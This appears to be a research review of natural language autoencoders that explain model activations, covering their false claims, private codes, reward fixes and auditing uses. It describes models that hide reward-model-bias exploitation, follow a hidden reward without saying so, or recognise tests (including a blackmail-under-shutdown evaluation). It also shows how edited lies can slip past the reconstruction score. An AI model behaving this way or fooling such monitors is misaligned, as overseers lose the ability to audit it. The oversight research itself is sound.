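The score is the cosine similarity between the original and rebuilt activations, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold. Suppose an explanation scores 0.84 and the threshold is 0.05. Changing "Korean history" to "car repair" lowers the score to 0.60, so that claim is grounded. Changing one king's name to another's lowers it only to 0.83, so the name is not grounded.

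The real explanations scored 0.84 on average, but few of their specific claims were grounded:

| Threshold | Grounded claims |
| --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

One language model that Dingeto tried for the rewriting often changed more than the intended claim, and these extra changes made grounding look about seven times as common. Dingeto therefore used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

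The figure of about 2% is a lower bound because reconstruction is not very sensitive to the text's content. In a related control, Dingeto tried to detect topics that the activations were known to encode, and succeeded only 28% of the time. If the audit missed grounded claims at the same rate, their true share at the middle threshold would be about 2.1 / 0.28 = 7.5%. This correction is rough because the two tests work differently, but it suggests that most specific claims would still be ungrounded.

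An ungrounded claim can be true, but the verbalizer often has little basis for it. Linear probes on single activations had a chance-corrected accuracy of about 6% for specific facts and about 18% for the general subject. A verbalizer that produces specific claims anyway has to guess many of them.

Dingeto also altered whole explanations to find out what the score does depend on:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remains |
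| --- | --- |
| Paraphrase it | 89% |
| Hide function words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide content words | 4% |

The content words together affect the score, even though few specific claims do so on their own. When an explanation mentions a dynasty, a royal court and a king, several of its words suggest Korean history, so naming the wrong king lowers the score only slightly. Dingeto concludes that the score mostly reflects the general theme. However, hiding the content words often hides the quoted token as well, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the theme from that of the current token.

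False claims lower the reconstruction score even less when someone chooses them for that purpose. In explanations for a version of Pythia-160M, a small language model, Dingeto replaced true words with false ones. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173 on average. The least damaging false word lowered it by only 0.022, about 87% less. Anyone who could edit the explanations could therefore insert a lie with little effect on the score.

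### False words that carry information

A false claim can also pass because the reconstructor depends on it. To study this, Dingeto needed activations with known content, so he trained small language models on artificial stories. Each story followed a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. He then trained NLAs on activations from a point after the object but before the activity.

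One story was about Mia, who is in a forest with a compass and later juggles and finds a bead. The NLA's explanation placed Mia at a market with a mirror and had her paint and find a shell. It still scored 0.94. Changing each word showed what the reconstructor was using:

| Word in the explanation | Word in the story | Drop when changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| market | forest | 0.10 |
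| mirror | compass | 0.11 |
| paint | juggle | 0.14 |
| shell | bead | 0.00 |

The only true word made almost no difference, while three false words were grounded. "Paint" is the strangest case because the story had not yet mentioned an activity when the model produced the activation. The word couldn't have described the activity, so it probably carried some other information.

If the verbalizer often writes "market" for activations from forest stories, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild a forest activation from "market", and the reward then favors the false word. Dingeto calls such wording a private code. These codes appeared in all five runs of standard training, although Dingeto had added nothing to encourage them.

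To expose the codes, Dingeto gave the explanations to an independent reconstructor, which had never trained on text from that verbalizer. For the parts of the story that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True claims that had been grounded stayed grounded, so it is unlikely that the new reconstructor was simply worse, since a worse one should have done badly on those claims too.

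Unlike the paraphrase and translation tests, swapping in an independent reconstructor can catch codes based on meaning, because that reconstructor has had no chance to learn the code.

The stories use a small, fixed vocabulary, so they don't show how common private codes are in NLAs for ordinary language models. Denamganaï did a similar swap and found signs of private conventions in the NLA for Gemma but not in the one for Qwen. For Qwen, false details probably pass mainly because they have little effect on the reconstruction, not because they belong to a code.

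### When other methods can check an explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't treat a good reconstruction as proof that an explanation is true. They recommend looking for recurring themes in the explanations, forming hypotheses from them, and testing those hypotheses with other methods. They did this throughout their case studies, which is their best defense against the objection that reconstruction doesn't establish truth.

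Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. That language appeared in the NLA's explanations long before the model wrote in it, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a non-native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and then found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

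In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations indicated that the model had already worked out 491 and was relying on that result, and an attribution graph supported this account. In both cases, the confirmation came from evidence other than the reconstruction score.

Šekrst and Geld accept these findings but object that such confirmation is missing for the problems auditors most want NLAs to reveal, such as hidden objectives, strategic deception and a model's unspoken belief that it is being tested. Researchers can plant a hidden objective in an experimental model and see whether an NLA reveals it, but a production model has no planted objective to compare the NLA's explanation with.

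Anthropic's researchers can't observe whether Opus 4.6 believes it is being tested, so they varied the conditions. Explanations suggested awareness of a test more often in evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. Steering the model's activations toward or away from such awareness also had the expected effect. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that responds to artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format could change in the same way. The experiments support the claim that something inside the model differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that "the model believes this is a test" correctly describes the difference.

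That objection is sound, but Šekrst and Geld go too far in concluding that such cases can't be checked independently. The researchers didn't know the cause of the language switching in advance either, yet they used the explanations to find evidence they could inspect. A hidden objective might also leave traces in training data or behavior. If a search finds nothing, however, researchers can't tell a false explanation from a true one whose evidence they missed.

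Researchers can establish the ground truth for some claims about a model's processing. Denamganaï tested whether a hint had caused a model's answer by giving models multiple-choice questions with the hint and rerunning the questions without it. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

Šekrst and Geld propose a routine check for claims about what an activation does. Researchers would change the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and they should mark the claim as unverified. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target model's activation and test whether the model's behavior changes as the claim predicts. Nearly all the claims in Dingeto's audit would have failed the first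 step, though they were about the input, not the model's reasoning.

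## How often are activation explanations false, and what lowers the rate?

In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, most claims about the input text have no basis in it. Lek and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, split each explanation into separate claims and compare them with the text that the target model had read. A claim counted as supported if the text stated or implied it, as contradicted if the text ruled it out, and as unsupported otherwise. Their main measure, assertion risk, is the share of claims in the last two groups:

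assertion risk = (contradicted + unsupported) / (supported + contradicted + unsupported)

| Target model | Assertion risk | Share of the explanation taken up by such claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% |

One text read "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". An NLA for Qwen correctly described the passage as giving someone's real name, but it gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead of Di'Jonn Grizzell.

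Explanations with errors like these can still carry a lot of information. A second judge, which saw only the explanations, answered questions about the text's topic, tense, sentiment and similar properties correctly 79 to 86% of the time. It picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates 97 to 99% of the time.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA with a different judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they say sometimes miscategorizes claims. They call the rate of false claims substantial. Claims about themes, such as "this concerns Joseon dynasty records", were right more often than claims that named a person or cited a quotation.

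The forum post *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations produced by an NLA its author trained for Qwen3.6-27B had no support in the text. The figure covers only these specific claims, and would probably have been lower if it had included themes.

The measured rate also depends on what counts as a false claim. Suppose an explanation makes ten claims, of which the text supports two, contradicts three and leaves five open. Its assertion risk is 80%, because eight claims are unsupported. If only contradictions counted as false, the rate would be 30%, and if the judge also excluded the open claims, it would be three out of five, or 60%. Bazzani and Mossing exclude claims that their judge considers uncheckable, so their measure of claim accuracy isn't just 100% minus assertion risk.

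The choice of texts also affects the result. Lek and colleagues measured assertion risk on texts from 12 classification datasets, some as short as the sentence about Jonn Hart. An explanation of up to 150 tokens can easily contain more claims than such a short text could support. Bazzani and Mossing used random positions in web documents and chats.

Two groups using different judges got similar results, at least for Qwen2.5-7B. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026), which describes the altered warm starts discussed earlier, reports that 7.6% of claims were true in the normal run. Lek and colleagues' figure for the released NLA implies that 7.4% of its claims were supported. The match is partly luck, since Zhang and Turner's judge gave partial credit and their NLA trained on less data, but both figures indicate that most claims from NLAs for this small model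 are wrong.

### Claims the rates don't cover

These rates cover only claims about the input text, which a judge can check by reading it. Lek and colleagues' judge skipped predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation, and the same limit applies to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results. When an explanation describes the model as trying to please the user, a judge usually can't tell from the text whether that is true.

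Denamganaï quotes other researchers who found that an explainer's checkable claims were largely false and therefore put "low confidence on the trustworthiness of the unverifiable claims". That is a sensible default, but it doesn't give an error rate for the unverifiable claims, because the explainer could be better or worse at describing the model's reasoning than at describing the text.

A claim that the text doesn't support can still be right about the model. When early versions of Opus 4.6 mistook English-speaking users for Russians, the explanations that mentioned "Russian" were apparently accurate about the model, though nothing in the prompt justified it. Such cases probably account for few of the errors, since a model is unlikely to have represented three wrong names for Jonn Hart.

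Omissions don't affect the rates, so a verbalizer can lower its error rate by saying less. In Denamganaï's test, the explanations never mentioned the hint that had caused the model's answer, and a count of false claims would not include this omission.

### Whether training raises the rate

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, which they take as a sign that reinforcement learning doesn't directly encourage confabulation. Šekrst and Geld find the same result less reassuring, arguing that the rate should have fallen if the reward favored true claims.

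Lek and colleagues, who retrained NLAs for three open models, report that confabulation rose with reconstruction quality. The correlations with FVE were 0.78 for Qwen, 0.90 for Apertus and 0.96 for Gemma. However, these are correlations with an index that also includes bad writing:

index = ½ × (assertion risk now / assertion risk at the start + writing defects now / writing defects at the start)

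If assertion risk rises from 75% to 80% while writing defects double from 0.7 to 1.4 per explanation, the index rises from 1 to about 1.53, and nearly all of the increase comes from the writing defects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw writing quality decline, so the two groups agree on the writing half of the index.

A smaller disagreement remains, because assertion risk also rose by itself in the open-model runs. Lek and colleagues' two measures of false content, assertion risk and the share of the explanation made up of false claims, rose by up to 11 percentage points. Zhang and Turner's normal run also became less accurate. By contrast, Bazzani and Mossing report that all their evaluations, including claim accuracy, improved over the first 100 rounds of training.

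The target models, judges and warm-start texts all differed, and any of these could explain the different trends. Outside researchers can't easily check, because Anthropic released NLAs only for open models and has not released its evaluation code. The correlations are also weak evidence about causes, since anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with FVE. But the evidence gives no reason to expect that more standard training will solve the problem.

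### Trusting themes and repeated claims

The easiest remedy is to read the explanations differently. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that appears at several tokens. To test the second rule, they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token had already appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true.

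This is probably because the verbalizer may fill in a missing detail differently each time, while information that the activations carry persists from token to token. If explanations name one Korean king at one token and another king at the next, but mention a royal court at both, the court is more likely than either king to reflect what the activations carry.

The researchers applied this reasoning to the rigged tool that returned 492 instead of 491. The explanations mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its own answer. They therefore concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

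The rule fails when the verbalizer repeats a mistake, as it did with the word "book" in descriptions of the Taboo models. The rule can also lead a reader to dismiss a true claim. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations of the Taboo models mention the secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's reply than anywhere else, so an auditor looking for repetition might ignore the one explanation that revealed it.

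### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues call their alternative to the usual reward Flow-NLA. To show what the usual reward misses, they use four equally likely activations, which average to (0, 0): right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1).

Suppose the activation is "right" and the verbalizer writes "horizontal". This rules out two of the four possibilities, but the other two also average (0, 0). If the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 when the activation is "right" and 4 when it is "left", averaging 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. No other guess of length 1 has a lower average error in either case, so on average the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true and useful statement.

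Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a different task. Training adds random noise to the activation, and the reconstructor receives the noisy version together with the description. It then has to work out what the noise was, which amounts to recovering the original. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6 in each dimension and moves "right" to (0.55, 0.5):

| What the reconstructor receives | Best estimate of the activation | Squared error |
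| --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy activation only | (0.48, 0.41) | 0.44 |
| Noisy activation and "horizontal" | (0.91, 0) | 0.01 |

Without the description, "right" and "up" are almost equally likely. The word "horizontal" rules out "up", and the error nearly disappears, so the verbalizer now earns a reward for it. The full reward adds up the errors over many noise levels:

reward = −½ ∫ (average of ‖ε − ε̂‖²) dλ

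Here ε is the noise, ε̂ is the reconstructor's estimate of it, and λ runs from −8, where the input is almost all noise, to 8, where it is almost clean. The levels in between matter most, because the reconstructor can recover a nearly clean activation regardless of the description, and with almost pure noise the task becomes ordinary reconstruction again.

Lek and colleagues compared this method with their own NLAs trained in the standard way:

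| Target model | Assertion risk, standard training | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims were still false or unsupported with Flow-NLA, because the new reward, like the old one, doesn't check them against the text. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can still favor unsupported wording, and that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

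### Rewarding true statements

A more direct approach is to reward the verbalizer for accuracy. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* added a simple fact score to the reward. The score is the share of names and numbers in the explanation that also appear in the text. If an explanation mentions Jake and 17 and the text contains only Jake, the score is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the average score on new texts rose from 0.124 to 0.417, while the FVE stayed at about 0.42.

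The FVE stayed stable even though false details had carried much of the information. When the author replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in an explanation with others of the same kind, the FVE fell by 0.219. Rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by only 0.072. Dingeto found that few specific claims affect the reconstruction, but that audit changed one claim at a time, so the remaining details may have compensated for the altered one. The post's result suggests that true details can be as useful for reconstruction as false ones.

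False explanations can easily get a high fact score. For example, "Jake is dead" scores as well as "Jake is alive" if Jake appears anywhere in the text. The score was also part of the training reward, so it probably rose more than overall accuracy did. The results come from only one model.

Bazzani and Mossing used a language model as the judge instead. Claude Opus 4.8 read the text and four sampled continuations of it, then gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. They added this to the usual reward:

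reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.0213 × (s − 5) / 4

The judge was instructed to give high marks for specific, correct claims, almost no credit for vague but true ones, and heavy penalties for wrong ones. Claims that the judge couldn't check didn't affect the score.

Despite these instructions, the explanations became vague when the researchers penalized false claims throughout training. For example, one text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The supervised NLA described an academic event, probably at a university, involving Korean language or culture, which is accurate but much less informative.

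They therefore added the judge only for the final 50 rounds, after 500 rounds of ordinary training. Claim accuracy improved substantially, and judged vagueness rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. Only one of their other evaluations got meaningfully worse. The NLA was less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

That loss may reflect a more general drawback. The judge rewards agreement with the text, but a reader already has the text and wants to know about the activation. Lek and colleagues avoided this kind of supervision because it could steer explanations away from information that only the activations contain. This supervision also doesn't directly train the verbalizer to be accurate about the model's reasoning, since the judge doesn't score claims about that reasoning.

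### Preference training

Zhao and colleagues' method, Activation Verbalization through Preference Optimization (AVPO), uses one model to reconstruct the input text from an activation and another to answer questions using only the reconstruction. The first model starts with ordinary training on texts of up to 64 tokens. This training weights every token equally, so it penalizes a wrong name no more than a wrong "the".

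The second stage teaches it which errors matter. For each activation, the model writes eight reconstructions, and each gets a score:

score = λ₁ × gist + λ₂ × detail + λ₃ × anchors

The weights λ add up to 1. The gist and detail scores measure how well another model can answer questions about the text from the reconstruction. The anchor score compares proper nouns and numbers:

anchors = 2 × shared / (number in the text + number in the reconstruction)

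Suppose a text about an awards ceremony has two anchors, Carl Reiner and 2002. A reconstruction with the right year and the wrong host scores 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Adding another invented name lowers the score to 0.4. Training then takes pairs of reconstructions and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The researchers repeat the process for up to six rounds.

When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model explained activations from Llama 3.1 8B, four rounds of training raised the gist score from 0.35 to 0.63 and the detail score from 0.43 to 0.62. Training only on the better reconstructions helped very little, so the gains evidently depended on including the bad examples too. On clinical summaries, which were unlike its training data, AVPO's explanations contained made-up patient names far less often than those from verbalizers trained to answer questions.

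These scores measure how much of the text a reader can recover, not the share of claims that are false, so they aren't comparable to an NLA's assertion risk.

### Training the target model to be readable

Dingeto's probes suggest that the activation often doesn't contain the fact a verbalizer gets wrong, and better rewards can't fix that. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for grounded claims. The reward rose because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but an independent check of individual claims found no improvement.

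Dingeto's alternative, RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), changes the target model. The researcher chooses some content in advance, such as the object in each story, and adds small linear predictors that have to read it from the activations at one layer. The target model and the predictors train together:

loss = language-modeling loss + w × prediction loss

If the predictors can't recover "compass" from an activation from the story about Mia, the loss goes up, so the target model learns to keep that information in a form a linear probe can read. The weight w sets how much this matters compared with predicting the next word.

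This worked on the small story models. Newly trained probes recovered the chosen content every time, and the explanations from new NLAs described it accurately in nearly every case, without using private codes. The language-modeling loss rose by only 0.001.

The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. With 64 chosen words, a probe ranked a text containing a word above one without it 97 to 99% of the time, compared with 77 to 80% for a model without RECAP. RECAP increased language-modeling loss by 0.010 with 64 words, which was too small to distinguish from zero, and by 0.14 to 0.20 with 512 words. A new verbalizer stated the chosen content truthfully 44 to 46% of the time, compared with nearly zero for the control, but it still misreported more than half of what a probe could read.

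The probe can therefore check the verbalizer. It ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP, and it still caught lies an adversary had written to preserve the reconstruction score. This check works only for content that someone chose before training, and only the model's developer can apply RECAP. Pythia-160M is also tiny by current standards, and nobody can list in advance everything an auditor might need to know about a larger model.

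## Do the explanations predict and change what the model does?

Explanations can be checked against the model's behavior as well as the input text. A model may not use everything its activations contain, so *Representation Without Control* (2026) treats reading combined with steering as a stronger test than reading alone. Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. With an NLA, a researcher can edit the explanation and use the reconstructor to turn the edit into a direction.

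### From rabbit to mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's explanation of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme before writing the line.

To test this, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the explanation. The reconstructor built an activation from each version, and they took the difference:

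Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

They then added this direction to the model's own activation h at the line break:

h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The constant α sets the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as h. At that strength and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%. Some lines were incoherent, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". When they replaced h entirely with the activation rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". There, the NLA read the layer where earlier research had located the planning, so the choice of layer may explain some of the failures.

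The experiment shows that a direction built from the explanation can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the explanation, because whatever the two versions share largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The edit also left the invented phrase about a white jacket in place. Whether or not the model had planned anything, the direction may just make it more likely to write "mouse", a word the researchers had put into the edited text.

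### From reward to penalty

In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones without naming the desired answer. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

According to the NLA's explanations at the end of the formula, even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average at that one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanation had captured a belief that influenced the model's choice.

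Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the direction carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalized. The experiment would then show that the state at this token affects the choice, but not whether that state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output.

The random direction doesn't rule out this reading, because it only tests whether any disturbance would have the same effect. A better control would make the same edit to an explanation that was wrong about the original reward. If that edit worked equally well, the accuracy of the original explanation would not have mattered.

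The behavior also depends on the size of the reward and on small numerical details, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### Diagnoses confirmed by other evidence

An explanation can also suggest a cause that researchers then confirm by other means, as happened when Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations consistently mentioned the language the model would switch to and almost never any other foreign language.

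In the Russian case, "Russian" appeared in the explanations before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". This suggests that the word "vodka" was not the cue. The training data contains translated prompts paired with untranslated responses, which anyone with access to the data can confirm without relying on the NLA. But only retraining without these examples would show whether they caused the behavior.

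An attribution graph provided a check on the explanations for the case where a rigged calculator returned 492 instead of 491. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model was reading the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to both its own result and the tool's, but more strongly to its own. The graph doesn't test the explanations' references to deception.

The NLA may not have been necessary for thinking of these causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, described the behaviors from four of the NLA case studies without giving the causes. They then asked two Claude models that predated the NLA paper to guess. The table shows how often the published cause was among the first three guesses:

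| Behavior | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering in another language | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Ignoring the calculator's result | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Repeating an answer its own working contradicts | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made the causes easier to guess. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one is right, and repeated mentions of Russian in an explanation can help narrow the list. Karvonen and colleagues argue that choosing between hypotheses is more important to test than generating them, because a capable model can usually generate the right one.

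### Signs that a model suspects a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes it and behaves differently as a result. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may suspect one without saying so. To look for unwritten suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses. They flagged the transcript if a language model judged that any of the 50 explanations showed awareness of being evaluated. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

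By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed suspicion in writing. According to Anthropic, the rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding. It was below 1% on ordinary conversations from users who had allowed Anthropic to use their data for training.

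The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently has a chance p of mentioning a test, the chance of flagging a transcript from n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5%, sampling 50 tokens flags 22% of transcripts, while sampling 10 tokens flags 5%. The 26% figure therefore doesn't mean that the model believed it was being tested 26% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

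The measure can also miss awareness that is plain from the text. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The NLA measure detected awareness less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. Part of the gap arose because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the explanations of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it.

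For the steering test, the researchers used a direction derived from prompts saying that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering toward awareness of being tested raised the measure and steering away lowered it. But they added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result may partly show that the NLA can detect the direction they inserted.

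Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic avoids this problem. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just measured a compound in the lab. Across eleven evaluations, measured awareness was no higher with the rewritten prompts than with the originals, though several differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld's objection still applies, since the explanations could be a response to the artificial format. The results also don't show that any suspicion changed what the model did.

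### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs in an auditing game, using the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploits flaws in its reward model. Other researchers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide this.

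The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model knew about these biases and was exploiting them. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and ran the NLA on the response. Some of the explanations linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

Without access to the training data, agents won 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connected those habits.

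The NLA's own training used only generic text, which did not teach it about the Oxford study. But the researchers built it from the altered Haiku model, which had been trained on the documents, so the verbalizer started with the same hidden knowledge as its target. It may have supplied some of the connection from that knowledge. This can still help an auditor find the objective, but it makes the successful audits weaker evidence that the NLA decoded the objective from the activations.

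The scoring may also have favored the NLA. The researchers thought an earlier grader gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals, so they changed the grader's instructions. They adjusted it until it matched their own judgments of 22 reports, then kept it fixed for all the runs.

How much an NLA helped depended on what else the agent could use. When agents could search all the training data, an NLA still raised their success rate. When they could search only the pretraining data, they often found the invented study in it almost at once, and the NLA added nothing. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. Even in the setting where NLAs helped most clearly, more than five out of six audits failed.

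### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model would do on a changed input. Mayne and colleagues compare an observer's accuracy with and without the explanation:

normalized gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 84%, it removes a fifth of the errors, so the gain is 0.2. A negative gain means the explanation misled the observer.

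Mayne and colleagues applied this to explanations that 18 models wrote of their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. The gains ranged from 11 to 37%. Between 5 and 15% of the explanations led all five observer language models to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and wrote that it preferred not to take active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

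Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations on a wider range of behavior, including mistakes that nobody had planted. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which works in four steps:

1. Run a model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have another language model pick out unexpected behavior.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in different ways and measure how often the behavior still occurs.
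4. Have a separate judge check whether these experiments support the agent's explanation.

One example comes from Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. A user asked it to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 makes the range 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly described the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this error in 1 of 30.

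The parameter names apparently caused the model's error. It occurred about 57% of the time when the parameters were called "upper" and "lower", but only about 10% of the time with "multiplier" and "offset". Removing the surrounding program made no real difference, so the agent could rule out the program as the cause.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a certain edit would change a behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the answers clear, they counted a claim as true only if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false only if it was at most 15. A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

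In some runs, the predictor could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The predictor could read the activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

The table shows the results on 1,294 claims about Gemma for three predictors. The score is the chance that a predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

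| What the predictor could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| NLA | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them clearly lowered Gemini's. Using a different target model, more tool calls or more tokens per call did not help either. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimizing each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

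### Explanations that leave out the cause

The NLA's explanations usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but almost never connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, Karvonen and colleagues found only 3 (0.6%) where an explanation explicitly stated that one caused the other. Running the NLA on every token of the conversation raised this to only 1.2%, so the choice of tokens was not the main reason the rate was low.

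Weaker hints were more common. They appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones, so they carried some information about which claims were true. But adding them to a prediction based on the conversation improved the score by only 0.001, so nearly all of that information was already available from the conversation.

The tools did influence individual predictions. In one case, Gemma recommended a model that can't generate text for use in a chatbot. The predictor had to estimate whether Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's explanations gave no sign that Gemma represented the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. The predictor therefore lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25, and Gemma kept its recommendation.

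In another case, the NLA's explanations misled the predictor. Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", although the user had not named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because the explanations mentioned famous streamers, the predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and predicted that changing the default would make no difference. However, changing the default eliminated the behavior.

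Overall, the tools made predictors more likely to expect no effect. With the NLA, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. When the explanations didn't mention a cause, the predictor may have taken that as evidence that there wasn't one.

A model's own written explanations didn't help on CHIVE either, though they did in Mayne and colleagues' test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks do. Mayne and colleagues used decisions based on a few listed facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, while CHIVE uses odd behavior in long, open-ended conversations.

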